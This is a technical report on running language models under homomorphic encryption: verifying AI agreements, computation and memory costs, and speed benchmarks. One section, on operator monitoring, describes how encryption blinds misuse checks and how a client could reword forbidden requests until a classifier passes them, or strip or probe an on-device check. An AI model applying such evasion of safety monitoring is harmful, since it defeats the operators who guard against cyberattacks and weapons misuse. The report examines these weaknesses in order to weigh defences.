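The weakest premise is that verification would cover every relevant computer. A proof shows what one computer did with given inputs, but it can't rule out that another computer did something else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding a processor to AI chips that could make verifiable claims about what each chip has done and will do, but this gives no information about chips without one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that verifying a property of all of a model's answers is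 difficult, partly because inspectors would need to know everywhere the model runs.

States would have to look for undeclared computers by other means, such as satellite images, intelligence work, and records of chip sales and electricity use. Because the supply of chips is finite, the more chips a state has accounted for, the fewer it can have in hidden data centres, unless it also makes chips in secret. But if a state declares a million chips and its rival's estimate could be wrong by 5%, as many as 50,000 chips might be missing from the declaration. The largest models in 2025 took tens of thousands of chips to train, according to Harack and colleagues. Encrypted checks could therefore confirm that declared data centres follow the rules while a violation takes place in an undeclared one.

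A one-bit verdict reveals little, but an inspecting state that can choose its questions could learn a lot from a series of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any number between one and a million. Even a single answer can be valuable. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the secret test checks whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and the answer reveals a weakness. The states should therefore agree in advance on the number and type of questions.

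The inspected state will also want to know what a secret test is for. It can examine the program, but not the hidden test data, and can refuse to run it, though refusing may look like an admission of guilt. Harack and colleagues suggest letting neutral states examine the tests, or using public programs to check whether the secret tests do what their designers claim. However, a sophisticated designer could make a test that passes the public checks. Whether a state accepts the remaining risk will depend on what it has to hide. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, says in a short article that a scheme suitable for road-traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets.

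### What the Oxford report proposes

Harack and colleagues call their goal "verifiable confidential computing". Nobody else could see a state's computations, but the state could later prove exactly and completely what it had done. They know of no system that achieves this and propose two ways to approximate it. Neither relies on homomorphic encryption, because the final checks run on plaintext in a neutral data centre that both states have inspected and jointly control. The process has four steps:

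1. Inspectors from both states examine the hardware in the inspected state's data centre and make sure that data can enter or leave only through monitored connections.
2. As the computers work, trusted hardware produces commitments to the code, data and weights, and sends them to the other state.
3. The inspected state later sends the records themselves, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre, where a program confirms that they match the commitments.
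4. The neutral data centre runs the other state's tests inside enclaves, gives both states the results and deletes the records.

In one version, the enclaves built into recent AI chips produce the commitments. These chips are already on sale, but NVIDIA did not design the enclaves in its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a state can tamper freely with machines on its own territory. The report therefore recommends monitoring the hardware continuously with cameras and other sensors.

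The other version puts new devices on the data centre's network to make commitments about all the traffic. These devices could use older, simpler chips that both states can inspect. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and nobody knows how to examine one completely without destroying it. No such network system exists yet, and the report does not settle how costly or difficult it would be to build.

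FHE could replace the neutral data centre. The states could run the tests on ciphertexts under a joint key, so neither would have to trust the centre's hardware with its secrets. They would also have to trust less hardware to rely on the result. Harack and colleagues argue that digital verification usually has to cover the whole system, from the chips upwards, but make an exception for some cryptographic proofs, because the checker has to trust only the computer used to check the proof. FHE could not replace the inspections or the trusted hardware that connects the records to real computations.

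For the near term, the report recommends researching whether enclaves can resist attacks by states, developing the network devices, and planning a neutral data centre. It advises governments to start tracking AI chips, develop partly secret tests, and build AI data centres away from military sites so that inspectors see less that is sensitive. Harack's article in Lawfare says that confidential computing is probably enough to get started.

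Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, are also working on verification systems that states could introduce soon. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya outlines a privacy-preserving check that rival states could add to existing data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says low-tech methods will probably be critical if states need verification in the near future.

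### When secrecy or a proof is enough

FHE alone keeps a client's questions confidential if the operator runs the right program and only reads what it can. If the operator might cheat, the client needs a proof of correct computation even if it cares only about secrecy, because the client's reactions to malformed answers can reveal its key.

A developer who rents an untrusted data centre also mainly needs secrecy. The developer has a readable copy of the weights, so it can rerun a few requests itself and compare the answers. A data centre that cheats on 5% of requests has less than a 1% chance of passing 100 random checks. But if the developer passes answers on to customers, it needs a proof for every answer. Otherwise, the data centre could return encrypted weights in place of an answer, and the developer would decrypt them and send them to an accomplice among the customers.

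Running a secret test on a secret model requires both encryption and a proof that the computation was done correctly. Without the proof, the developer could encrypt a made-up good score with the evaluator's public key.

If the test is public, a zero-knowledge proof is enough. The developer can run the test on its readable weights and publish the score with the proof. Two states could do the same if their agreement involved no secret tests, and each would run the agreed program on its own records. Harack and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs potentially ideal for balancing transparency against security. But they judged such proofs impractical at scale in 2025 because they require enormous computation, and doubted that they could answer most questions about AI governance. They added that major advances could overturn many of their report's conclusions.

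### An operator that cannot watch for misuse

An operator that can't read requests won't notice when someone asks for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Encryption would end the automated monitoring that OpenAI applies even to customers with zero data retention, and it would appeal most to people who want to hide what they're doing.

Encrypting access to Llama 3.1 8B gives criminals little that they don't already have, because anyone can download the model and run it unobserved. Encryption is a much greater concern for powerful models whose developers keep the weights secret, because it prevents monitoring, one of the few safeguards that still work after someone has tricked such a model into helping.

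**Checks under encryption.** The server could run a classifier, a smaller model that recognises dangerous requests, on the encrypted conversation. Let its verdict c be 1 for dangerous and 0 for harmless. The server then computes

(1 − c) × answer + c × refusal

and the client receives either the answer or a refusal. The operator doesn't learn which. If the classifier has a tenth as many weights as the main model, it adds very roughly a tenth to the computation.

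The verdict has to be almost exactly 0 or 1, which is hard to achieve in CKKS. For example, if 500 stands for a word in a dangerous answer, 3 stands for a refusal, and the verdict c comes out as 0.99 instead of 1, the client decrypts 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 3 = 7.97. If the client can estimate c, it can subtract 2.97, multiply by 100 and recover the 500. Pushing the verdict closer to 0 or 1 takes more multiplications and remains unreliable for borderline cases.

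A client could also reword a forbidden request until the classifier let it through, and the operator wouldn't see the failed attempts. To limit this, the server could keep an encrypted total of each client's verdicts and refuse every request once the total reached a threshold. This works only while the client keeps the same key. The operator still couldn't investigate an incident, correct a false alarm or learn about new kinds of misuse. It could block repeat offenders if it could read the verdicts, but the client would have to help decrypt them, and each verdict would reveal something about the request.

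The client's device could run the classifier before encrypting the prompt. This takes far less computation because the device works with plaintext. But a determined client can remove the check, or use its copy of the classifier to revise a dangerous request until it passes.

**Proofs of compliance.** The client could instead send a zero-knowledge proof that the classifier had approved the exact text inside the ciphertext. Removing the check would then be useless, though the client could still test prompts against it. The device has to prove that it ran the entire classifier, which is a neural network, and this may be too much work for a phone. The proof also covers only the prompt, and a harmless-looking prompt can lead to a dangerous answer. The operator could demand a similar proof about each answer before accepting the next request, but by then the client would already have the answer.

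An enclave is a compromise that requires less computation. It could run the classifier on readable text and release only the verdict. Users could check which software was running, but they would again have to trust the hardware. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance as one of the worst possible failures, and suggests that it may be possible to have both privacy and verification.

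Operators could also limit encrypted access to vetted customers, such as hospitals and banks. This would probably prevent more misuse than an encrypted classifier and would require no new cryptography. But it would exclude many individuals with good reasons for privacy, and operators would still have to rely on each customer to supervise its staff.

Encrypted weights create a related problem for governments, because a data centre that can't read its customers' programs can't report a forbidden training run. It can still see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so governments could still partly enforce a limit on computation, but not a ban on particular training data.

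## Why encrypted computation costs so much more

BERT-base is a small language model that analyses text but doesn't generate it. On one NVIDIA B200 GPU, it can process 128 tokens in about 5 milliseconds. With the tokens encrypted, *Cerium* took 28.3 seconds on the same GPU, about 5,700 times as long. For the larger Llama 3 8B, encrypted processing took about 12,000 times as long as unencrypted processing.

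Other estimates are higher. In August 2026, Trivedi put the overhead for a small encoder (a model of BERT-base's type) at about five orders of magnitude (100,000 times). The estimate divides the ten minutes that an older system, THOR, took to run BERT-base on one GPU by an assumed 5 milliseconds without encryption. It therefore reflects THOR's speed more than that of FHE in general. Cerium took 66 seconds on a single A100, the type of GPU that THOR used. *Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2026 survey by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, found a gap of roughly four orders of magnitude.

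All these figures compare one encrypted run with one ordinary run. An ordinary server can usually process many short prompts together in little more time than it takes to process one, while a single encrypted prompt uses the whole GPU. Encryption therefore probably increases the cost per prompt by a larger factor than it increases the running time.

### Hundreds of bytes for each number

A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials. If each has 65,536 coefficients and the modulus is 1,600 bits, each coefficient takes 200 bytes and the ciphertext takes about 26 MB. It holds 32,768 numbers, so each number takes 800 bytes, 400 times the 2 bytes that language models normally use.

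Real systems come close to this. Cerium uses polynomials of the same length and a modulus of up to 1,446 bits, so a ciphertext takes up to 24 MB, or about 27 MB when each piece of a coefficient is stored in a 32-bit word. *BTS* (2021), a design for an FHE chip, used polynomials twice as long and ciphertexts of 56 MB, or almost 900 bytes per number. Some systems halve the expansion by putting a second number in the imaginary part of each slot, as Lim and colleagues describe.

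The modulus has to be this large mainly because of bootstrapping. In Cerium, the modulus is a product of about 52 primes of 28 bits each. One bootstrap uses up 33 of them, or 924 bits, and leaves 18 for the model. Shorter polynomials would not help, because at the same level of security, halving their length roughly halves the largest safe modulus, and bootstrapping alone would then use up all of it.

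A ciphertext shrinks as the server computes, because rescaling drops primes from the modulus. With one prime left, the ciphertext takes up about 0.5 MB, or 16 bytes per number. Designers therefore try to schedule the largest matrix products just before a bootstrap, when the ciphertexts are small.

The weights also take up more memory, even though the operator leaves them unencrypted. To multiply a ciphertext by a list of weights, the server must first encode the list as a polynomial with the ciphertext's modulus. Many packing methods also repeat each weight many times to reduce the number of rotations. For Llama 3 8B, this expands the weights from 16 GB to 112 TB, a factor of 7,000. Cerium reduces this to 982 GB by choosing layouts in which the weights repeat at regular intervals. The encoded polynomial then contains long runs of identical values, and the server stores each value only once.

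### What one multiplication involves

Processors can't multiply 1,600-bit numbers in one step, so FHE software stores each coefficient as its remainders after division by the primes whose product is the modulus. If the modulus is 35 = 5 × 7, the number 17 becomes the pair (2, 3), its remainders after division by 5 and 7. The number 4 becomes (4, 4). Multiplying the pairs entry by entry gives 8 and 12, which leave remainders 3 and 5. The only number below 35 with those remainders is 33, which is also the remainder when 17 × 4 = 68 is divided by 35. If the modulus is a product of 48 primes, a server can replace each multiplication of large coefficients with 48 separate multiplications of small numbers.

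For each prime, the server multiplies polynomials with the help of the number-theoretic transform, which converts coefficients into values. With 65,536 coefficients, the transform takes 16 rounds, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536. In each round, the server groups the numbers into 32,768 pairs and replaces each pair (x, y) with

(x + wy, x − wy)

where w is a known constant and the arithmetic is modulo the prime. This step, known as a butterfly, contains one multiplication. One transform takes 16 × 32,768 = 524,288 butterflies. That is a lot of work, but multiplying every coefficient by every other would take 4.3 billion multiplications.

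Servers normally keep ciphertexts in the form of values, so the multiplication itself needs no transforms. They become necessary afterwards, when the server has to shorten the result from three polynomials to two by key switching. It splits the extra polynomial into pieces, extends each piece to a larger modulus, multiplies the pieces by the evaluation key and returns to the original modulus. Changing the modulus requires coefficients, so the server has to convert back and forth. Choi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theodosian*, analyse a typical case with 48 primes, 12 extra primes for the larger modulus, and four pieces. The work in that case comes to:

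| Step | Transforms | Small multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the polynomials of the two ciphertexts | 0 | 13 million |
| Split the extra polynomial and extend the pieces | 240 | 277 million |
| Multiply the pieces by the evaluation key | 0 | 31 million |
| Return to the original modulus | 120 | 138 million |

Multiplying 32,768 pairs of encrypted numbers takes about 460 million small multiplications in total, or 14,000 per pair. A rotation takes nearly as many because it needs the same key switch. Multiplying by unencrypted weights needs no key switch and takes only about 200 small multiplications per number before rescaling. All of these counts fall as the ciphertext loses primes.

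GPUs are also built for different arithmetic than FHE needs. Their fastest circuits multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which is precise enough for ordinary AI, while FHE needs exact remainders of 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Programmers can split each large number into 8-bit parts, but *FHECore* (Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system in which splitting and reassembling took nearly 40% of the transform's time. To reduce this mismatch, *Zephyr* (Seo and Min, 2026) rewrites the arithmetic of encrypted transformers to use 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones.

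### Waiting for memory

Faster arithmetic would help less than these counts suggest. Choi and colleagues removed the essential arithmetic from the main routines of an FHE program on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's fastest consumer GPU, leaving only data movement and some bookkeeping. This made the output meaningless, and the routines ran only 7% to 20% faster, because the GPU had been waiting for data most of the time.

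The key switch in the table above moves 786 MB through the GPU's memory, more than 1.5 bytes per multiplication. The evaluation key alone takes up about 126 MB, too much for the GPU's 98 MB of fast cache memory, and the server uses each number in it only once per key switch. Even in a single transform, the 65,536 numbers for one prime take up 256 KB, but a group of cooperating processor threads can share only 100 KB of the fastest memory. The GPU therefore has to do half of the transform, write the results to slower memory, and read them back for the other half.

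Earlier papers support this. *Does Fully Homomorphic Encryption Need Compute Acceleration?* (2021) calculated that every basic CKKS operation performs less than one arithmetic operation per byte fetched from main memory. *GME* (2023) describes a key switch as performing hundreds of transforms and fetching about 112 MB of key data.

A whole bootstrap moved 53 GB in Choi and colleagues' tests. Even at full speed, the GPU would have needed 8.8 milliseconds to move that much data. Their software took 15.2 milliseconds, so better programming could make it at most 1.7 times as fast unless it also moved less data. Newer algorithms that moved 44 GB cut the time to 12.8 milliseconds.

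By contrast, Daksha and colleagues found that transforms took 66% of the running time after they applied known remedies for the memory problem. In simulations, an extra arithmetic circuit made whole programs about twice as fast. However, the software library they used takes 337 milliseconds for a bootstrap on an A100, while Choi and colleagues' software takes 32 milliseconds on the same type of GPU. Slow software can spend much of its time on avoidable instructions, and memory becomes the main limit once programmers remove them.

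Cerium's results also show how much memory use affects speed. Compressing the weights cut the time for BERT-base on one GPU from 266 to 82 seconds without changing the model or the calculation. Planning where to store each intermediate result, instead of reserving and releasing memory during the run, cut the time further to 33 seconds.

### Matrices and rotations

Each token vector in Llama has 4,096 numbers, so a 128-token prompt has 524,288. These numbers take up 1 MB unencrypted and about 420 MB when encrypted in 16 full-size ciphertexts.

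The server has to rotate the ciphertexts many times to multiply these vectors by the weight matrices. Trivedi estimates that multiplying one of BERT-base's 768-number vectors by a square matrix takes 28 rotations, each lasting 15 to 30 milliseconds on a single processor thread. The whole product takes about half a second, compared with less than 0.1 milliseconds without encryption.

A matrix product often comes out in a different layout from the one the next step needs. Rearranging it takes more rotations and usually a multiplication by a mask of zeros and ones, which uses up a level. One common method needs three levels for each product because it rearranges both matrices first. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to one level for products with an unencrypted matrix. It lets the layout change from one product to the next and rearranges the unencrypted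 matrix to match, which uses no levels. It also stores a single copy of that matrix and computes the shifted versions as needed, since storing every version would take too much memory.

*ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a packing that needs fewer rotations. Transformers split Q, K and V into parts called heads and merge the results afterwards. ELLMo does both within the matrix product, with no extra work. Together with changes to softmax and normalisation, this packing made BERT-Tiny 1.4 times as fast as the best earlier systems, while accuracy fell by between 0 and 1.5% on three language tests. BERT-Tiny is a very small model, so the gain for a chatbot-sized model could be quite different.

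A more radical solution is an encryption scheme that can multiply matrices directly, such as GL, which Gentry and Lee proposed in 2025. Its ciphertexts and keys are so large that a straightforward program would need terabytes of GPU memory even for a small language model. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) made GL fit on a 32 GB consumer GPU by working on one slice of a ciphertext at a time and keeping the weights at their original size until they are used. It ran BERT-base on a batch of 256 inputs in about 30 minutes, an average of 7.04 seconds per input. Batches like this are useful to a hospital with thousands of letters to classify, but not to someone waiting for one answer.

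### Replacing softmax with polynomials

Softmax, normalisation and the activation function in the feed-forward network all have to become polynomials. A polynomial's degree largely determines how much computation it needs. A polynomial of degree 15 uses four levels and one of degree 127 uses seven. The number of ciphertext multiplications grows at about the square root of the degree, so it roughly triples from degree 15 to degree 127.

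On one B200, Cerium took 36 milliseconds to evaluate BERT's activation function, GELU, and 74 milliseconds to compute a softmax, excluding the softmax's bootstraps. Multiplying the encrypted query and key matrices took 41 milliseconds. Each of these steps takes longer than running the entire model unencrypted.

Park and colleagues reduced softmax from 13 levels to 8. They divide the inputs by a constant so that a degree-15 polynomial can approximate the exponential. Then they undo the division by squaring the results twice, normalising each time to keep the numbers from becoming too large or too small.

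Each normalisation requires one over a square root, which takes a polynomial of degree 128. But a row of 128 attention scores needs only one such factor, so the server can compute the factors separately in ciphertexts that are mostly empty. Park and colleagues put the empty slots to use by splitting the polynomial into a sum of squares. For example,

x⁴ + 3x² + 1 = (x² + 1)² + x²

The server computes x² + 1 in one half of the slots and x in the other, squares both halves in one operation, and adds them with a rotation. It can split the smaller polynomials again in the same way, so the number of operations grows with the logarithm of the degree instead of its square root.

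Better algorithms have already made encrypted computation much faster. NEXUS, a well-known earlier system, took 5,378 seconds to run the feed-forward part of BERT-base on a batch of up to 32 inputs. *LEAF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 53.4 seconds in the same environment by combining faster matrix multiplication with a better method for activation functions.

Designers can also change the model to suit the encryption. *HEAT* (Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights and the approximations together, so that the model learns to work with approximations that need less computation. But this requires retraining, and the result differs somewhat from the model the client asked for. Such changes make published speeds hard to compare. According to Al Badawi and colleagues, only 20% of the implementations they surveyed both ran an unmodified standard model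 and encrypted the whole prompt.

### Very large values

A polynomial approximates a function well only within a chosen range. For small x, 1 + x + x²/2 is close to eˣ. At x = −0.5 it gives 0.625, where the true value is 0.607, but at x = −10 it gives 41, where the true value is 0.00005. To cover a wider range, the server needs a polynomial of higher degree, and because it can't determine which numbers are large, it has to use that polynomial for all of them.

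Large language models have a few internal values that are far larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found inputs to the normalisation step as large as 2,244. They used two methods from ordinary machine learning to reduce these outliers without retraining.

Some of the outliers appear when the model first encounters certain special tokens. Park and colleagues put a few of these tokens before every prompt and calculated their keys and values in advance. The tokens are the same for everyone, so they reveal nothing about the client and need no encryption. This alone reduced the largest input to the normalisation step from 2,244 to 7.65.

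Other outliers always appear in the same positions of a token's vector. Rotating the vector, in the geometric sense, spreads them out. For example, a rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length. The operator builds the rotation and its reverse into the neighbouring weight matrices beforehand, so the model gives the same answers. In one of the matrix products of the feed-forward network, the largest result fell from 311 to 12 with the extra tokens, to 15 with the rotation, and to 1.9 with both.

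Smaller values also help with bootstrapping, which requires numbers between −1 and 1. The server divides by the largest expected value, called the bound, before the bootstrap and multiplies by it afterwards, which also multiplies the error. A bound of 8 loses three bits of precision, while a bound of 2,244 would lose about eleven. In simulations, Park and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B predicted text as well with 12 bits of precision as in the usual 16-bit format. With a bound of 2,244, a 12-bit bootstrap would leave only about one bit.

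The ranges come from test prompts, so an unusual prompt might produce values outside them. Park and colleagues set cautious limits for the polynomials, whose results can be badly wrong outside their range. A bootstrap only loses some precision if a value is slightly too large. Still, the operator would never see the error, and the client would see only a strange answer. Cerium's developers list robustness to unfamiliar and deliberately harmful inputs as future work.

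### Bootstraps in every layer

For a 128-token prompt, Cerium performs 997 bootstraps in BERT-base and 5,890 in Llama 3 8B. That is about 83 for each of BERT-base's 12 layers and 184 for each of Llama's 32. Each bootstrap takes 14.5 milliseconds on one GPU, so bootstrapping accounts for roughly half of the running time in BERT-base and a third in Llama.

The number of bootstraps depends on where the server refreshes its ciphertexts. Refreshing takes the least work where the data fit into few ciphertexts, and the most in attention. Park and colleagues allow prompts of 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted. The attention score between an encrypted token and a readable one is itself encrypted, so each of the 32 heads has 128 × 4,096 encrypted scores. The scores from all the heads would fill 512 ciphertexts of 32,768 numbers, and refreshing each ciphertext once at Cerium's speed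 would take more than seven seconds per layer. Park and colleagues therefore made this part of the calculation short enough to need almost no bootstraps.

Guzelhan and colleagues reduced bootstrapping by up to 46%. Before taking exponentials, a server normally has to find the largest score through a long sequence of comparisons. Guzelhan's team replaced this search with a statistical estimate and avoided some of the divisions in normalisation.

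### A cache that grows with every token

For Llama 2 7B, each new token adds 4,096 keys and 4,096 values to the server's cache in each of 32 layers, or 262,144 numbers in all. These numbers take up 0.5 MB unencrypted but about 210 MB when encrypted in eight full-size ciphertexts, so a conversation of 500 tokens would need more than 100 GB.

The server can save most of this space by storing the cache with few primes left. But it then has to do the attention products with ciphertexts that have hardly any levels, or refresh the cache first. Adding a new token's keys also takes masks and rotations, because they have to go into particular slots of ciphertexts that already contain other tokens. If the server gives each token its own ciphertexts instead, many slots may remain empty.

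*Cerium* covers only the processing of the prompt and leaves the encrypted cache for future work. Park and colleagues built an encrypted cache. On eight RTX 4090 GPUs, each layer took 1.03 seconds per generated token, including 0.63 seconds for attention. The large weight matrices took much less time, although they make up most of the arithmetic in an unencrypted model.

### Choosing the next token

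A model's vocabulary often contains 32,000 tokens or more. To find the highest-scoring token under encryption, the server could compare the scores in pairs, then compare the winners in pairs, until one remains. With 32,000 tokens, this takes 15 rounds. Each comparison is a high-degree polynomial, so the rounds use up many levels and require several bootstraps.

*Hyperion* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws a random token instead, as chatbots normally do. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The server adds them up from left to right to get the running totals 0.5, 0.8 and 1. It then takes a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.6, and compares it with all the totals at once, giving 1 for each total that is larger than the number and 0 for the others. The result is (0, 1, 1). Subtracting from each value the one to its left gives (0, 1, 0), which marks the second token.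 Tokens with higher probabilities cover more of the range between 0 and 1, so the random number is more likely to fall on them.

This method needs only one round of comparisons, and the number of rotations grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. On a GPU, *Hyperion* took 0.14 seconds to sample from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about a hundred times faster than earlier work. That time covers only the sampling, but it is short compared with the roughly 33 seconds per token that Park and colleagues' system takes to run all 32 layers. However, if the random number falls very close to a running total, the comparison polynomial may give 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, and the server then selects a mixture of two tokens.

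To continue the text, the server also needs the chosen token's vector. An ordinary server would look it up as a single row in a table, but this one can't read which token was chosen, so it has to multiply the encrypted marks by the vectors of the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that multiplication uses 131 million weights.

### Every branch, every time

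Ordinary programs save a lot of work by checking a condition and running only the branch that applies. An FHE server can't tell whether the condition is true, so it has to run both branches in full and combine the results, as it would with the answer and the refusal in an encrypted misuse check. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row, each leading to different work, create 1,024 possible paths.

A standard transformer has few such decisions, but many of the largest models are **mixtures of experts**. They contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If a model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, an ordinary server computes only those eight. A server working on encrypted data has to compute all 128 and multiply the results of the 120 unused experts by zero, so this part of the model takes 16 times as much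 work, on top of the usual overhead.

The client could decrypt the router's choices and tell the server which experts to run. This would avoid the extra work, but the operator would learn which experts handled each token in each layer. Experts respond to different kinds of text, so the pattern could reveal something about the prompt. Every layer would also require a message to the client and back. For encrypted use, a model that applies all its weights to every token, such as Llama 3.1 8B, is a better choice than a mixture of experts with the same number of weights, because the mixture loses the advantage of running only some of its experts for each token.

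Encryption also prevents the server from stopping early, because it can't read the values that would show when to stop. A model ends its answer with a special token, which the server can't recognise under encryption. The server has to continue to the maximum length unless the client decrypts the tokens as they arrive and tells it to stop. Some models also skip their last layers when a token is easy to predict, but an encrypted server would have to run those layers anyway. Within a layer, Newton's method for division could stop after two steps for some numbers but needs five for others, so the server always does five.

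**Tool use** consists almost entirely of decisions. A model that writes software may run a program, read the error message, and try something else, anywhere from three to three hundred times. To do this under encryption, the server would have to run every tool the model might have chosen at every step, up to a fixed limit on the number of steps. It would also have to run programs it can't read, using the universal circuits described earlier. In practice, the client's device has to run the tools, as it would for a web search. The client then has to stay online, and each tool use adds another encrypted prompt for the server to process.

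Without branches, the sequence of operations is the same for every prompt, so software can plan it completely in advance. Cerium prepares the whole calculation as a fixed graph and sends it to the GPU in large blocks instead of issuing thousands of separate commands. This made its test programs 7% to 14% faster.

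## How fast encrypted language models run

As of early December 2026, the fastest encrypted language model was Bel-0, which takes 4.8 seconds to start answering a short prompt and then writes 1.7 tokens per second. It needs eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs to serve a single user. Earlier systems for models of about the same size took from 43 seconds to several minutes to read 128 encrypted tokens, and some of them don't go on to write an answer.

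### What a speed figure has to state

A model reads a whole prompt in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes. Under encryption, 128 tokens fill the ciphertexts' slots well, while a single new token can leave many of them empty. Bel-0's speed could correctly be reported as 27 tokens per second, for reading a full 128-token prompt, or as 1.7, for writing. In the time it takes to read that prompt, it could write only about eight tokens.

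Prompt length matters just as much. Park and colleagues report that MOAI took 225 seconds to run Llama 3 8B on one A100 GPU with an eight-token prompt. *Cerium* took 555 seconds on the same type of GPU, but with a 128-token prompt, so it was more than six times as fast per token. A system may also encrypt only part of a long prompt, as Park and colleagues' own does.

Adding GPUs shortens the wait but usually increases total GPU time. Cerium processes a Llama prompt in 241 seconds on one B200 and in 43 seconds on eight, using a total of 344 seconds of GPU time, 43% more than on one. Park and colleagues gained even less when they went from four RTX 4090 GPUs to eight. Processing the prompt became 1.7 times as fast, but generating text became only 1.15 times as fast, so the extra four GPUs helped little with long answers.

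Some published times are calculated from the times of individual layers rather than measured on a full run. Park and colleagues timed one of Llama's 32 layers and multiplied by 32. This is a reasonable estimate because the layers have the same structure, but it leaves out the choice of the next token and any problems that appear only when all the layers run in sequence. Cerium's developers say their system runs Llama 3 8B 85.6 times as fast as NEXUS. But the NEXUS figure comes from adding up the times of separate layers for an eight-token prompt, without the time spent moving data in and out of memory, then scaling the total to 128 tokens.

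Speed also depends on whether anyone decrypts intermediate results, because a client that picks each token itself saves the server some work. Other systems combine homomorphic encryption with multiparty computation. One of them, BOLT, took 91 seconds to run BERT-base on 128 tokens, even on a fast local network.

Designers can make any FHE system faster by choosing smaller, less secure parameters. Most recent systems aim for 128-bit security, which means the best known attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cerium, Bel-0 and Park and colleagues' system all use this level, so their times are comparable in this respect. Cruder polynomials also save time but can make the answers less accurate, so a comparison should also check that each system gives roughly the same answers as the unencrypted model.

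A rough calculation can expose implausible speed claims. Suppose somebody reports 80 tokens per second for encrypted Llama 3 8B on a desktop processor. The model has 16 GB of weights, and generating text for one user requires reading all of them from memory for every token. At 80 tokens per second, that is 1,280 GB per second, more than ten times what an ordinary desktop processor can manage. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would reduce this to 320 GB per second, still about three times too much. The processor couldn't generate 80 tokens per second even without encryption, so the figure must describe something else, such as one encrypted part of a layer, a much smaller model, or the combined output for many prompts.

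### Results for whole models

BERT-base analyses text but doesn't generate it, so it has no writing speed. Moon and colleagues presented THOR, the first of these systems, in 2025. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes Themis, which is included in the Llama 3 results for one H100. Themis's developers also ran THOR on the same model and GPU for comparison.

| System | Model | Encrypted tokens in the prompt | GPUs | Time to read the prompt | Time per token written |
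|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 | one A100 | 602 s | – |
| *Cerium* | BERT-base | 128 | one A100 | 66 s | – |
| Cerium | BERT-base | 128 | eight B200 | 8.8 s | – |
| THOR | Llama 3 8B | 128 | one H100 | 1,652 s | not given |
| Themis | Llama 3 8B | 128 | one H100 | about 366 s | not given |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 128 | one H100 | 370 s | not covered |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 128 | eight H100 | 62 s | not covered |
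| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 128 | eight B200 | 43 s | not covered |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | last 128 of 4,096 | eight RTX 4090 | 85 s (estimate) | 33 s (estimate) |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 128 | eight B200 | 4.8 s | 0.59 s |

Much of the progress comes from better software. On the same type of GPU, Cerium ran BERT-base nine times as fast as THOR. Cerium also became much faster within a year. In January 2026, Park and colleagues cited 295 seconds for its Llama run on eight H100s and 134 seconds on eight B200s. The version its developers presented at a conference that autumn took 62 seconds on the H100s and 43 on the B200s. Older comparisons with Cerium are therefore out of date, including Park and colleagues' remark that their system compares well with it on much cheaper hardware.

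Themis and Cerium finish within about 1% of each other on one H100, although they use different optimizations. Themis arranges the numbers in the ciphertexts to suit Llama, and saves levels based on how much error each part of the model can tolerate. Cerium compresses the weights and automatically merges small GPU operations into larger ones. These improvements might be combined, but their speedups wouldn't simply multiply, because both reduce some of the same traffic between memory and processor.

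Park and colleagues' system handles the longest prompts, but it would take about 55 minutes to write a 100-token answer. Faisal mentions a faster academic prototype, Sylph, which writes one token every 12 seconds.

Encrypted models are still much slower than unencrypted ones. According to *Cerium*, a CPU without a GPU reads the same 128-token Llama prompt in 1.5 seconds when nothing is encrypted. Eight B200 GPUs running Cerium take 29 times as long to read it encrypted.

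There is less evidence on quality than on speed. Cerium's encrypted BERT-base answered 69.3% of the questions correctly on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as the unencrypted model. For Llama, Cerium's developers used multiple-choice questions because the prompts were too short for the usual language-model tests. Park and colleagues tested quality only in an unencrypted simulation that added errors of the expected size.

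### Bel-0

Belfort, a company that grew out of the COSIC cryptography group at KU Leuven in Belgium, released a public preview of Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. The company's technical documentation gives its speed as 1.7 tokens per second, which De Poorter (2026) rounds up to two in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. A 100-token answer takes about 63 seconds, including the initial wait.

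De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, calls Bel-0 more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. The comparison is with Sylph, and 1.7 divided by 0.083 is indeed about 20. But Sylph may have run on slower GPUs, in which case less of the speedup comes from the software. Michiel Van Beirendonck, the company's chief technology officer, says encrypted models used to take minutes per token, which was true of some but not of Sylph.

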